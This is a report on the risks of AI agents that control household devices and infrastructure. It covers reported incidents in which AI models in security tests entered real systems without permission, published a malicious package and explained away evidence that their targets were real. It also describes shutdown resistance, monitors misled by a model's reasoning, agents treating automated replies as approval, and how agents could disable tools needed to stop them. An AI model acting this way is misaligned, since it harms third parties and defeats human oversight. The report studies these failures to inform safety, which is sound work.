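A stop that depends on the agent's own software is also less reliable than one that cuts the power. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* found that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to avoid being shut down. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributed such behaviour in a related software test to unclear instructions, because the models complied once told that shutdown took priority over the task. Clear instructions are still worth giving, but a circuit breaker works even if the instructions are unclear.

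Some actions happen too quickly for the owner to stop them. An owner has time to stop an agent that is deleting thousands of messages or overheating a house, but unlocking a door takes a single command and about a second. For actions like this, the owner needs a limit set in advance, such as a confirmation step or a rule that the agent may not unlock doors.

### What stays behind after the agent has lost access

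Suppose an agent controls a front-door lock, a thermostat and a car charger through a home hub, using a token with wide permissions. The owner comes home, finds the door unlocked and revokes the token. The hub then rejects any new commands from the agent, but the changes the agent has already made remain in place.

| What the agent left | Where it usually remains | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| An unlocked door | The position of the bolt | Turning the bolt by hand |
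| A target of 26 °C | The thermostat | Setting the temperature on the thermostat |
| A schedule that charges the car at 5 p.m. | The hub, the charger or both | Deleting it in each place |
| A new entry code | The lock | Deleting the code at the keypad or in the lock's app |
| A second token or user account | The hub | Revoking it separately |
| New firmware in the charger | The charger | A rollback if the charger allows it, otherwise another update from the maker |
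| A stranger's instruction in the agent's memory | The agent's own files or account | Deleting it before reconnecting the agent |

The things that are easiest to notice do the least lasting harm. Someone will turn the heating down within the hour. The charging schedule could run for weeks before anyone looks at a bill. If it delivers 7 kilowatts for two hours each weekday, at a time when electricity costs 25 cents more per kilowatt-hour than it does overnight, the extra cost is:

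7 kW × 2 hours × $0.25 × 5 days = $17.50 a week

The new entry code costs nothing, and the owner will see no sign of it until someone uses it. The owner should therefore lock the door first, then check the list of codes, and leave the charger until later in the evening.

Deleting the code can be difficult if the owner can only do it through an app that the agent also controlled. A keypad that accepts changes at the door avoids this problem. A mechanical key lets the owner back in, as it did for LockState's customers, but it doesn't cancel the stranger's code.

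Firmware updates are the hardest of an agent's changes to undo. Some hubs let an authorised program start one. If a device checks signatures, an agent could normally install only genuine software, though perhaps a version the owner had been avoiding. If the device also has anti-rollback protection, the owner can't reinstall the earlier version, even after revoking the agent's token.

The last row matters if the owner plans to use the agent again. Nassi and colleagues describe how hidden instructions could enter Gemini's "Saved Info", the notes it keeps between conversations. An agent with such a note might repeat the behaviour even after its owner had cleaned up everything else.

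Stolen tokens are another reason to revoke access as well as cutting the power. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed on the internet, Krebs on Security reported. Anyone who reached a badly configured one could read every credential that the agent used. A thief with a copy of the hub's token could keep sending commands to the lock while the agent's own computer sat unplugged on a shelf. (AI agents have also entered outside systems without permission, some of them during tests.)

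To find out what the agent changed, the owner needs a record that the agent could not edit. The hub's log is a good start if the agent's token did not allow it to delete entries. To undo the changes, the owner can restore a backup of the hub from before the agent was connected. This removes every automation the agent added, but not codes stored in the lock or firmware in the charger. A later backup could bring back the agent's old token, so the owner should check the list of tokens again afterwards.

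Most of this work is avoidable. If the agent had used Home Assistant's narrow connection, it could have changed the temperature or started the charger, but not created an automation or a user account. Windley suggests explicitly forbidding lasting changes, including changes to a lock's default settings. The owner would lose some convenience, because the agent could no longer set up a code for the cleaner.

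Time limits would shorten the list further. Many thermostats can hold a temperature for two hours and then return to their usual programme, and some locks can give a visitor a code that expires the same evening. If the agent could make only temporary changes like these, an owner who revoked its access at 6 p.m. could lock the door, and most of the other changes would expire by the next morning.

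## AI agents that entered real systems without permission

A restricted connection to the home hub limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the devices. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. The case most relevant to household devices began when a man wanted to drive a vacuum cleaner.

### Seven thousand robot vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Spain, was building an app to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding tool to help work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The tool was Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*. DJI's back end also accepted his credentials for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, which the same source attributes to a misconfiguration.

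Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reported that the credentials gave access to the vacuums' live cameras, microphones, maps and status. Azdoufal could also steer the vacuums, and he tested the controls and camera with a friend, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. He could watch the floor plan of a stranger's home take shape as a vacuum mapped it.

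A person directed this work, and *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the discovery as an accident. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the AI tool went looking for other people's vacuums. But an agent asked only to connect one vacuum to a game controller could run into the same fault, and its first test command might move someone else's vacuum.

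TweakTown's *Thousands of DJI vacuums hacked across 24 countries, remote access* reported that DJI patched the flaw promptly after learning of it. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the repair was still incomplete. Both may be right, because Azdoufal found further weaknesses, one so serious that The Verge withheld the details, as TechSpot noted. Since the main fault was in the back end, DJI could presumably fix it without updating any vacuums. DJI said it kept the data on servers in the United States, but someone in Spain could still access it.

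### Security tests that reached the real internet

AI developers test whether their models can break into computers, so they know what protections a model needs before release. In a common exercise, the model has to enter a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Testers often switch off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the model can do without them.

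In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its tests had broken out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were trying to get the test's solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the company failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

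The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found, and a later search found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic's model, Claude, was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines online. Anthropic alerted Irregular, the company that built the tests. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI two days later that OpenAI's models had entered a real website in the same kind of test.

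The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident that month. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would.

| Model | What it took the target to be | What it reached | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that it assumed was part of the exercise | A company database, from which it copied data and deleted records | Anthropic's review in July |
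| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, then a security company's database | Anthropic's review in July |
| An internal Anthropic model | Part of a replica of the internet, until it concluded that the target was real and stopped | One company's web application | Anthropic's review in July |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | The fictional target, which had the same name | A real website and the credentials for running it | Irregular's report on 29 July |
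| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Developers who were part of the exercise, on a website that was probably real | GitHub, a site for sharing code, where it tried to win over real developers and failed | AISI's security monitoring on 28 July |

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

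Outsiders noticed very little of this. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions. In June, OpenAI agents entered an Australian Medicare data portal but did not access anyone's medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the government heard about it almost three months later and that OpenAI apologised for the delay. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* that OpenAI's agents also targeted websites of the US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education during testing.

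AISI's live monitoring worked better. Its staff contained the activity within about an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers, but the tests had already been running for three days. The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts and knew of no harm to anyone, according to its paper, which Willison quoted. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In one of those runs, Mythos 5 left its account credentials in public for other agents to use and later wrote instructions for working together, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Stopping the agent that left the credential would not have cancelled it.

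### Agents that explained away the evidence

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe it. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence, writing that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the original record, changing the evidence it saw each time. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of single steps, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.

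Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly. The internal model that stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 was easier to stop, going ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

An agent that controls devices could make the same mistake. If engineers tell it that it is managing a simulated fleet while its commands reach real inverters, it may keep treating them as simulated even after the first complaints arrive. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been properly cut off from the internet. Engineers can check that a machine is disconnected far more easily than they can check whether a model is treating its environment as real.

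Supervising software can be misled too. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The fixed program that guarded a front door in the tests by Zhan and colleagues could not be misled this way because it never read the agent's arguments.

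In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This distinction is fair, since a household agent usually receives requests about heating and lights. But the January incident began after an early version of Opus 4.6 had been unable to abort its task. An agent that operates devices should always be able to give up its task and call a person.

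### A malicious package on 15 computers

Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the repository was simulated.

The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. In that time it ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to Mythos 5, which had no prior information about the company and used the credentials to enter a database.

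This incident is the most relevant to everyday objects, because they also receive software through a distribution system. An agent that puts harmful software into such a system does not have to find or enter each device, since the devices download the software themselves.

Anyone can register with PyPI and publish a package, while a well-designed device installs only firmware signed by its maker. But makers commonly build their firmware partly from public packages. If a maker included a harmful package without noticing, it would sign the firmware and send it out as genuine.

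How far a harmful version spreads depends on how often devices look for updates. If their checks are spread evenly through the day:

share of devices reached = hours until withdrawal / hours between checks

An update withdrawn after one hour would reach about 4% (1/24) of devices that check for updates daily. In a fleet of 100,000, that is about 4,200 devices, each needing manual repair if the update destroyed its firmware. With weekly checks, the number falls to about 600. If each device waited a day after a new version appeared and then confirmed that it was still available, the withdrawn update would reach none of them, but security fixes would also arrive a day later.

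### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its task

AISI then tested whether OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would attack software distribution without being asked to. Another AI system simulated the environment, so the model's actions could not affect anyone, and its hacking filters were off (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI told the model only to complete a security exercise.

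In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In a typical run, it wrote malicious code for the project and used fake identities to submit it for human review. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a full attack in 6.3% of runs. In a smaller set of tests, the older GPT-5.5 never did.

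In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, AISI gave the model clearer instructions, saying that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). That rate would still be far too high for an agent that manages a fleet's updates every day.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. The test always sent an automatic reply telling the model to use its best judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. A system that requires approval before an agent acts should therefore block the action until a person approves it, however the agent interprets the reply.

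AISI warned that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. If so, the 29.2% figure might not apply to real projects. But the behaviour can't be due entirely to the simulation, since Mythos 5 had done something similar on the real internet.

### A hardened company network

In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network with help from the security company SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier practice networks, had planted no weakness for the models to find.

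| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 runs succeeded. Another run could still fail, but a perfect score would have less than a 5% chance if the true success rate were below 78%.

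These results matter to device makers because they run their back ends on company networks. An agent that gained control of a back end might reach all of the maker's devices, even if each device were secure. It might still lack the signing keys, which a careful maker keeps separately.

The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats. The hacking filters and one of Windows' standard protections were off. The network had automatic defences but nobody watching it. It was small and ran entirely on local machines, whereas most organisations also depend on cloud services. A setup error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

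The lack of human defenders is probably the most important of these. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run that began at 6 p.m. would finish at about 9:30 the next morning, giving a night shift plenty of time to notice something. A small maker of locks or thermostats may well have no night shift, in which case the test was more realistic than it sounds.

### Whether an agent would know how to break a machine

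To damage a turbine, an intruder who has entered a plant's network still has to learn which signal controls what and how much strain the turbine can take, and then get past protections designed to prevent such damage. The details differ from plant to plant, and some are known only to the people who work there. On this view, an agent that is excellent at hacking would still be fairly harmless to physical equipment.

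The attack in Poland gives this argument some support, because the wind and solar farms kept generating after the attackers damaged their controllers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level.

AISI has tested models against a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that in May 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Success in a simulation does not show that the model could damage an unfamiliar real plant, where the documents may be wrong and the protections include valves and breakers that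 no software can change.

The titles on AISI's blog up to late October include no later result on industrial systems. The May figure probably understates what current models can do. Mythos Preview's score on an earlier simulated company network rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 between April and May, and models beat Zero Energy later in the year.

The need for expertise protects mass-produced devices much less than it protects power plants. An attacker has to study each power plant separately, but a method that works on one Romo probably works on every Romo with the same firmware. Azdoufal did not need to know about motors to steer a vacuum, because DJI's servers already accepted steering commands, and an AI tool helped work out how to send them. Solarman's platform similarly offered installers ready-made controls for solar plants.

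Stopping a device also does not require the knowledge needed to damage it precisely. LockState and Jeep accidentally disabled locks and cars with faulty updates. A careless agent with the same access could repeat either mistake without understanding how a lock or a hybrid engine works.

Anthropic has begun previewing a Model Hardware Standard with research laboratories and manufacturers. It is a shared specification for AI agents to operate physical devices safely. Such a standard should reduce mistakes by authorised agents, but it could also save an intruding agent some of the work of learning what a machine does. Devices would therefore still need to check who is sending the commands.

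The objection is therefore sound for deliberate damage to a particular plant, but less convincing when the harm is simpler and the devices are more alike. Removing 3 gigawatts from a grid falls in between, because the commands may be simple but would have to reach enough inverters at almost the same time.

### No takeover of devices for an agent's own aims

No AI agent in these incidents took over physical devices for aims of its own. A person directed the work with the vacuums. The agents in the laboratory incidents entered websites, accounts and databases. In the cases the developers have explained, the agents were trying to complete a test. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

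These findings depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not include everything that influenced them. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, is now investigating the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

A case involving devices could also have gone unnoticed. The fourth Claude incident took place in January and came to light in August, and Anthropic found it in its own records. The owner of a hijacked thermostat has no such records to search and would probably assume the thermostat was faulty.

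## Laws that require a delay, a safe fallback or a mechanical release

When a charger or car goes wrong, its owner may never learn whether an AI agent, an intruder or a bug caused it. Some laws require protections that can help in all three cases. Britain requires home car chargers to wait a random time before they switch on or off, and a United Nations regulation requires cars to cope with failed updates. The EU will soon require automatic security updates for many connected products, and China is about to require car doors that open without electricity.

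### Ten minutes at random

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* have applied in England, Wales and Scotland since 30 June 2022. They cover new chargers for homes and workplaces, but not public chargers, rapid chargers of 50 kilowatts or more, or simple cables that can't communicate. Most chargers must come with default charging hours that avoid the grid's busiest times, 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. Owners can change the default hours.

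The default hours could create a new problem if thousands of chargers start together at 10 p.m. Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), the enforcement body's guidance for sellers, notes that chargers could also start together when power returns after a cut or when an electricity tariff changes price.

Each charger must therefore wait between 0 and 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its rate. It generates a new random delay each time, to the nearest second. The delay also applies when the rate goes down, since a sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid too. Owners can cancel the delay if they are in a hurry, unless this would endanger someone.

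### What the delay does to a gigawatt

It takes about 143,000 home chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, to add 1 gigawatt of demand. If every delay is equally likely, the load grows steadily until the longest delay has passed:

load switched on = total load × seconds since the signal / longest delay in seconds

The regulations also require chargers to support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, in case the government later wants a longer delay. The table shows both.

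| Time since the signal | No delay | Delay of up to 600 seconds | Delay of up to 1,800 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,000 MW | 1.7 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 MW | 50 MW | 17 MW |
| 2 minutes | 1,000 MW | 200 MW | 67 MW |
| 5 minutes | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 167 MW |
| 10 minutes | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 333 MW |

Suppose the rotating machines on the grid store 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy, a low but plausible figure for Britain. By the same formula as for the inverters, a sudden gigawatt of demand would make the frequency start to fall by about 0.2 hertz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would be 2 hertz lower after ten seconds. With the 600-second delay, it would fall by less than 0.02 hertz in the same ten seconds, and power stations would have plenty of time to raise their output.

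Britain keeps reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, so its grid could probably withstand a sudden one-gigawatt change in demand without the delay. The delay matters more if the reserves are already in use, or if several gigawatts of chargers respond to the same signal.

The delay doesn't reduce the final load. If a street has 20 chargers, they will start about 30 seconds apart on average, but the local transformer must still supply all 20 by the end of the delay period.

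The delay also gives people time to react. If grid engineers noticed a suspicious surge after two minutes, 80% of the load would still be waiting to start. However, the only button the regulations require makes a charger start sooner, and they don't require any way for the engineers to call off the chargers that haven't started.

### Who could remove the delay

Software applies the delay, so an attacker who took over the chargers' firmware could remove it and switch every charger in the same second. To prevent this, chargers sold since 30 December 2022 must verify where an update came from and that nobody has altered it, and check their software again when they start. These checks would stop a forged update, but not one signed with a stolen key.

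The delay can also be avoided without changing the firmware. If owners can cancel it in an app, so can anyone with their logins, including an AI agent that manages their charging. The regulations also require that the maximum delay can be "increased or decreased remotely" but set no minimum for it, so an intruder in the back end might be able to reduce it to almost nothing.

The delay doesn't apply when another company directly controls the charger to help balance the grid. In *Smart charge point regulations explained*, myenergi tells owners of its chargers that it will enrol them in such a service, which its partner Axle Energy manages. The exemption has a good reason, since a charger that waited ten minutes would be useless in an emergency that lasts one minute. But it also lets a company that can switch thousands of chargers with one command do so without delay.

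A charger can measure the grid's frequency itself. If it skipped the delay only when the frequency was abnormal, it could still help in many emergencies, while a false command sent when the frequency was normal would have to wait. The delay would slow some useful services. Grid companies also use chargers to relieve overloaded local lines, and the frequency doesn't show those overloads.

### Charging without a network

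In Britain, a car charger must still be able to charge a car after losing its network connection. An owner who suspects that someone else is controlling the charger can therefore disconnect it from the Wi-Fi and keep using it. Eight Sleep's customers had no such fallback when their beds lost contact with a server in Virginia.

The regulations don't prevent the maker from stopping a connected charger. The Office for Product Safety and Standards notes that they require a disconnected charger to be able to charge, but don't specify how else it should behave. Such a charger might, for example, keep following a schedule that an agent had set.

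A charger that detects an unauthorised change to its software must notify the owner and otherwise stay off the network. This makes it harder for an intruder to keep using the charger, but it also prevents the maker from sending a repair. The guidance points to standards that suggest keeping a known good copy of the software on the device. The controllers at Polish wind and solar farms evidently lacked such a copy.

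### When a vehicle update fails

UN Regulation 156 took effect on 22 January 2021. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles whose software can change, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In the EU, it became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024.

If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. An update may start only if the vehicle has enough power to finish it. Zastrow (2021), of Jeep's owner Stellantis, presented the duty to restore the previous version in slides more than four years before the Jeep update failed.

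Lexploria's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the maker to tell the vehicle's user about an update beforehand, including its purpose, how long it will take, what will change and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded. If driving during the update could be unsafe, the maker must make sure the vehicle can't move.

Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156* defines a safe state as one "without an unreasonable level of risk". A car that won't start in its owner's driveway would arguably qualify. In *UNECE R156*, the software company itemis reads the regulation more strictly, saying that a failed update must not leave the vehicle inoperable. That reading would be better for owners, but the alternative of a safe state seems to allow a carmaker to leave them with a car that is safe but unusable.

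The Jeep update installed properly and cut the power later, on the road, so it might not have counted as "failed". The duty to restore the old software therefore might not have covered it, even in a country that applies the regulation. The maker would still have had to confirm beforehand that the update had passed its tests.

The duty to inform has a gap as well. The definition of a vehicle user includes drivers, owners, technicians and the manufacturer's own employees. On a literal reading, a carmaker could meet some of its duties by informing only its own employees. An approval authority would probably object if a carmaker tried this with private cars, but the definition gives little protection to a passenger on a bus or in a robotaxi.

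Approval authorities mainly examine how a carmaker manages its updates, and test a sample vehicle. The certificate lasts up to three years, during which a car could receive dozens of updates. The maker must keep records of each update and seek approval again if one affects a feature the authority approved. This is more practical than testing every update, but like Denmark's questionnaires about Yutong's buses, it relies on the maker to follow the process it described.

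GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists 61 parties to the regulation, and the United States isn't one of them. The regulation doesn't apply to motorcycles. It also doesn't cover a remote command that changes no software, such as a command to lock the doors, or a rule already in the vehicle, like the one that stopped Porsches in Russia.

### Automatic updates in Europe

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including thermostats, door locks and solar inverters. It excludes cars because they have their own rules.

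Annex I of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex I*, requires makers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these updates must install automatically by default. Makers must notify users of updates and give them an easy way to opt out or temporarily postpone them. In most cases, users must also be able to reset the product to its original state. A reset could remove settings that an agent had left behind, but if it also restored the original firmware, it might bring back old security flaws.

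Recital 56, one of the Act's explanatory notes, gives the reasoning, which Springlex reproduces. Installing security updates quickly is among the most important things users can do to protect their devices, and many don't get round to it. The recital makes an exception for critical and industrial environments, where an unexpected update could interrupt work. So controllers like those in the Polish substations probably wouldn't have to update automatically, but an inverter sold to a household probably would.

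The Act is only partly in force. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident affecting their products. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month for an incident.

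The rules on automatic updates start on 11 December 2027, along with most of the Act's other requirements. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) calls the year before that the law's final year of preparation. A lock that went on sale this week has to meet the reporting rules, but usually doesn't have to meet the update rules unless someone substantially modifies it after the update rules take effect.

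Makers will generally have to provide free security updates for at least five years. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a developer who calls the coming requirements "extremely heavy". A large company will meet them more easily than someone who sells one app, but a lock that lasts ten years is a security risk if its maker stops fixing it after two.

### The same connection repairs and disables

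If a Chinese company designs a new home solar inverter and sells it in Germany from December 2027, it will probably have to keep a connection through which it can install security updates, and leave automatic installation on by default. In the United States, that connection is part of the reason the inverter would be on the FCC's list. The American rule on connected cars also restricts who may maintain their software, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act makes whoever sells the product responsible for maintaining it.

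The disagreement is partly about which danger is more likely. Criminals routinely exploit known flaws in household devices, while deliberate shutdowns by makers are rare. For a baby monitor, automatic updates are clearly the better choice. The case for them is weaker for inverters, because one maker may be able to remotely update several gigawatts of them, so a single harmful update could affect people who never bought an inverter.

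Letting owners opt out of updates doesn't resolve this. An owner who opts out is safer from a harmful update but remains exposed to every flaw discovered later. If only a few owners opt out, the maker can still reach almost the whole fleet. Attackers could use old flaws against a similar share of the fleet if nearly everyone opted out.

Postponing updates is a better compromise for a single household. If a fault in an update is discovered within two days, someone who waits a week will never install the faulty version. But this works only because other people install it first. If everyone waited a week, the fault would be discovered a week later.

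Two provisions of the Act could help more. Makers must separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, so owners can accept a security fix without the new features. Automatic updates must also arrive within an "appropriate timeframe", which seems to leave room for a staged release. The maker could shorten the stages if attackers were already using the flaw that the update fixes.

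Neither provision protects owners from a maker that labels a harmful change as a security update, because the device can't verify the label. Moran suggests requiring a second signature on firmware, from the operator. That would help a company with a thousand inverters, but a household would need someone else, such as a grid company or a public laboratory, to review updates, and urgent fixes would have to wait for the review.

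### Doors that open without power

Many electric cars have hidden door handles, which lie flush with the body. On some, one motor pushes the handle out and another releases the latch, so a crash or battery fire that cuts the power can leave the door shut. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that about 60% of the 100 best-selling electric and hybrid models in China have hidden handles.

In October 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 caught fire after a crash in Chengdu, China. Bystanders couldn't open the doors, and the driver died. Gasgoo's *Mandatory Standard for Auto Door Handles Released with Comprehensive Details* refers to fatal hazards in several accidents. Requiring a mechanical release makes sense even if these accidents had different causes, because rescuers at a burning car have no time to find out why a door won't open.

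China approved GB 48001-2026, a mandatory standard for passenger cars and light commercial vehicles, on 28 January 2026. Every door except the tailgate must have an outside handle that can release it mechanically, with enough space for a hand to work the handle, according to All About Industries' *China's Authorities Issue Standard for Retractable Vehicle Door Handles*.

People inside must have a mechanical release too, and it must be visible and unobstructed. Michigan Public (2026) notes that in some Teslas, passengers in the back have to remove a speaker cover and pull a cable. These cars have a mechanical override, but a frightened passenger in a smoke-filled car is unlikely to find it.

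The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. Newly approved models must meet all of its requirements by 1 January 2028, and already approved models by 1 January 2029, according to China Daily's *China tightens vehicle safety rules with new door handle standard* (2026). Some other reports give 2027 for new models, presumably because part of the standard applies to them from then.

In *China bans hidden EV door handles, forcing industry-wide redesigns*, Li describes China as the first country to prohibit such handles. The standard doesn't apply to cars already on the road or to cars sold elsewhere, although carmakers may find it cheaper to use one design everywhere. It covers only the doors, so a passenger could get out of a car stopped on a busy road but would still have to cross the traffic. A passenger in one of Baidu's stalled robotaxis in Wuhan stayed inside for that reason.

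### Time, a way back and a handle

| Requirement | What it gives people | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay in Britain | Time to react before the full load arrives | An owner's login, the back end, a grid-balancing service or new firmware |
| Charging without a network in Britain | Local control of charging | New firmware |
| Restoring a vehicle's software under UN Regulation 156 | A way back after a failed update | An update that installs properly and fails later |
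| Automatic updates in the EU | A way to repair security flaws quickly | An owner who opts out, or a harmful update from the maker |
| Mechanical door release in China | A way out that doesn't depend on software | Damage to the door or the release |

An inspection of a mechanical door release, like one of the wiring in Ruter's bus, stays valid after software updates, but a charger's random delay would need to be tested again after each one.

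But a mechanical part can protect only a function that someone can operate by hand, and nobody could stop 143,000 chargers by hand within ten minutes. A regulator could give the delay some of the same independence by requiring each charger to apply it with a separate chip that over-the-air updates can't change. Even if an attacker with the maker's signing key replaced the rest of the chargers' software, the gigawatt would still take ten minutes to arrive. The government could no longer lengthen the delay remotely, so it would have to choose between 600 and 1,800 seconds before the chargers left the factory.

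## Whether remote control helps or hinders people in stopping an AI

Grid engineers with ten minutes to call off a surge of car chargers would still need phones that work and doors that open. The argument that remote control makes an AI harder to stop is about such ordinary tools, and it has four steps:

1. Stopping a misbehaving agent takes working tools, such as phones, vehicles, doors and power switches.
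2. More and more of these tools obey software that someone can change from a distance.
3. An AI agent could gain the ability to change that software.
4. The agent could then disable the tools, deliberately or by accident, when people need them.

### What people need to stop an agent

How many tools people need depends on where the agent is running. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres is technically fairly simple, but tracking down one that has spread could be effectively impossible. To stop an agent in a known building, someone needs a way in and access to a circuit breaker. If there are copies in several countries, people need to make phone calls, travel, and persuade many companies to help. Even an ordinary repair depends heavily on such tools, as Rogers staff found in 2022 when they couldn't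 phone each other.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. If an agent has queued a harmful update for 100,000 thermostats, switching off the agent doesn't cancel the update, and someone still has to get into the back end to do that.

Plenty of evidence shows that cars, locks and badge readers run software that someone can change remotely, but nobody has counted how many of the tools people would need in an emergency could be disabled that way. People can avoid this risk fairly cheaply for the few tools they would need most. A company, for example, can keep an ordinary circuit breaker, a metal key and an old diesel van, none of which needs a server.

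### From entering a network to disabling the tools

There is only partial evidence that an AI agent could change a device's software. Agents have already entered real companies' systems, and malicious software can damage machinery. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of Stuxnet, a program that took over the controls of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and physically damaged them, apparently without any AI. But no agent is known to have entered a manufacturer's network and then sent firmware to its devices. Keeping signing keys offline might prevent that second step, though an agent may need only an installer's login to send commands.

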